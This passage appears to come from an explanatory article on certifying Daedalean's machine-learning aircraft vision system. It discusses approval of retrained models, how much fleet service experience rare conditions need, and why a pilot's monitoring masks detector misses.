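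The comparison would also make regular updates easier to approve. Gouverneur told Scerri that Daedalean can periodically load an improved version into the aircraft, but PilotEye took more than three years to get through two audits. Authorities can't repeat the whole process for every version, so they would have to agree in advance on the tests a retrained model must pass.

### How far service experience can fill a gap

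Suppose the tests did not cover some condition, and the manufacturer hopes to fill the gap with data from aircraft in service. Showing a failure rate below 1% in that condition takes 300 approaches without a failure. The table gives the time the fleet of 100 aircraft would need to collect them.

| How often the condition occurs | Examples per year | Time to collect 300 |
|---|---|---|
| One approach in 100 | 1,500 | 10 weeks |
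| One approach in 10,000 | 15 | 20 years |
| One approach in a million | 0.15 | 2,000 years |

Service experience can quickly fill gaps for common conditions, but a careful developer would already have included most of those in the test data. The conditions most likely to be missing are the rare ones. The time needed falls in proportion to fleet size, so 1,000 aircraft would still need two years for the second row.

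Until the examples arrive, the aircraft flies with a system that nobody has tested in that condition. This is acceptable only if a failure would do little harm, which is the main reason for starting with an advisory product. Alarie says that the authorities would not have accepted a fully autonomous system right away, and that Daedalean wants them and the pilots to become comfortable with a modest system first.

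A safe record with a pilot watching is weaker evidence that a system would be safe without one, because the pilot corrects the system's mistakes. Suppose a traffic detector misses one aircraft in 100, and the pilot overlooks one in 100 of those. On average, one in 10,000 meetings with other aircraft is then dangerous. After 3,000 meetings, there is a 74% chance that no dangerous encounter has occurred, although the detector has missed about 30 aircraft. If an autopilot relied on the same detector without a pilot keeping watch, each of those misses could be dangerous. A manufacturer that wants to use the record to support a more critical function therefore has to count all the detector's misses, including those the pilot caught.

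Alarie compares the gradual approach to the introduction of fly-by-wire, in which computers transmit the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. Early systems had mechanical backups, which manufacturers later removed. That history supports starting cautiously, but engineers wrote fly-by-wire software from detailed requirements, so they had evidence of its correctness as well as flying hours. For a camera network with known misses, flying hours would have to provide much more of the evidence, and a fleet of 100 aircraft would need a century of operation without a failure to support the rate allowed for a hazardous condition.
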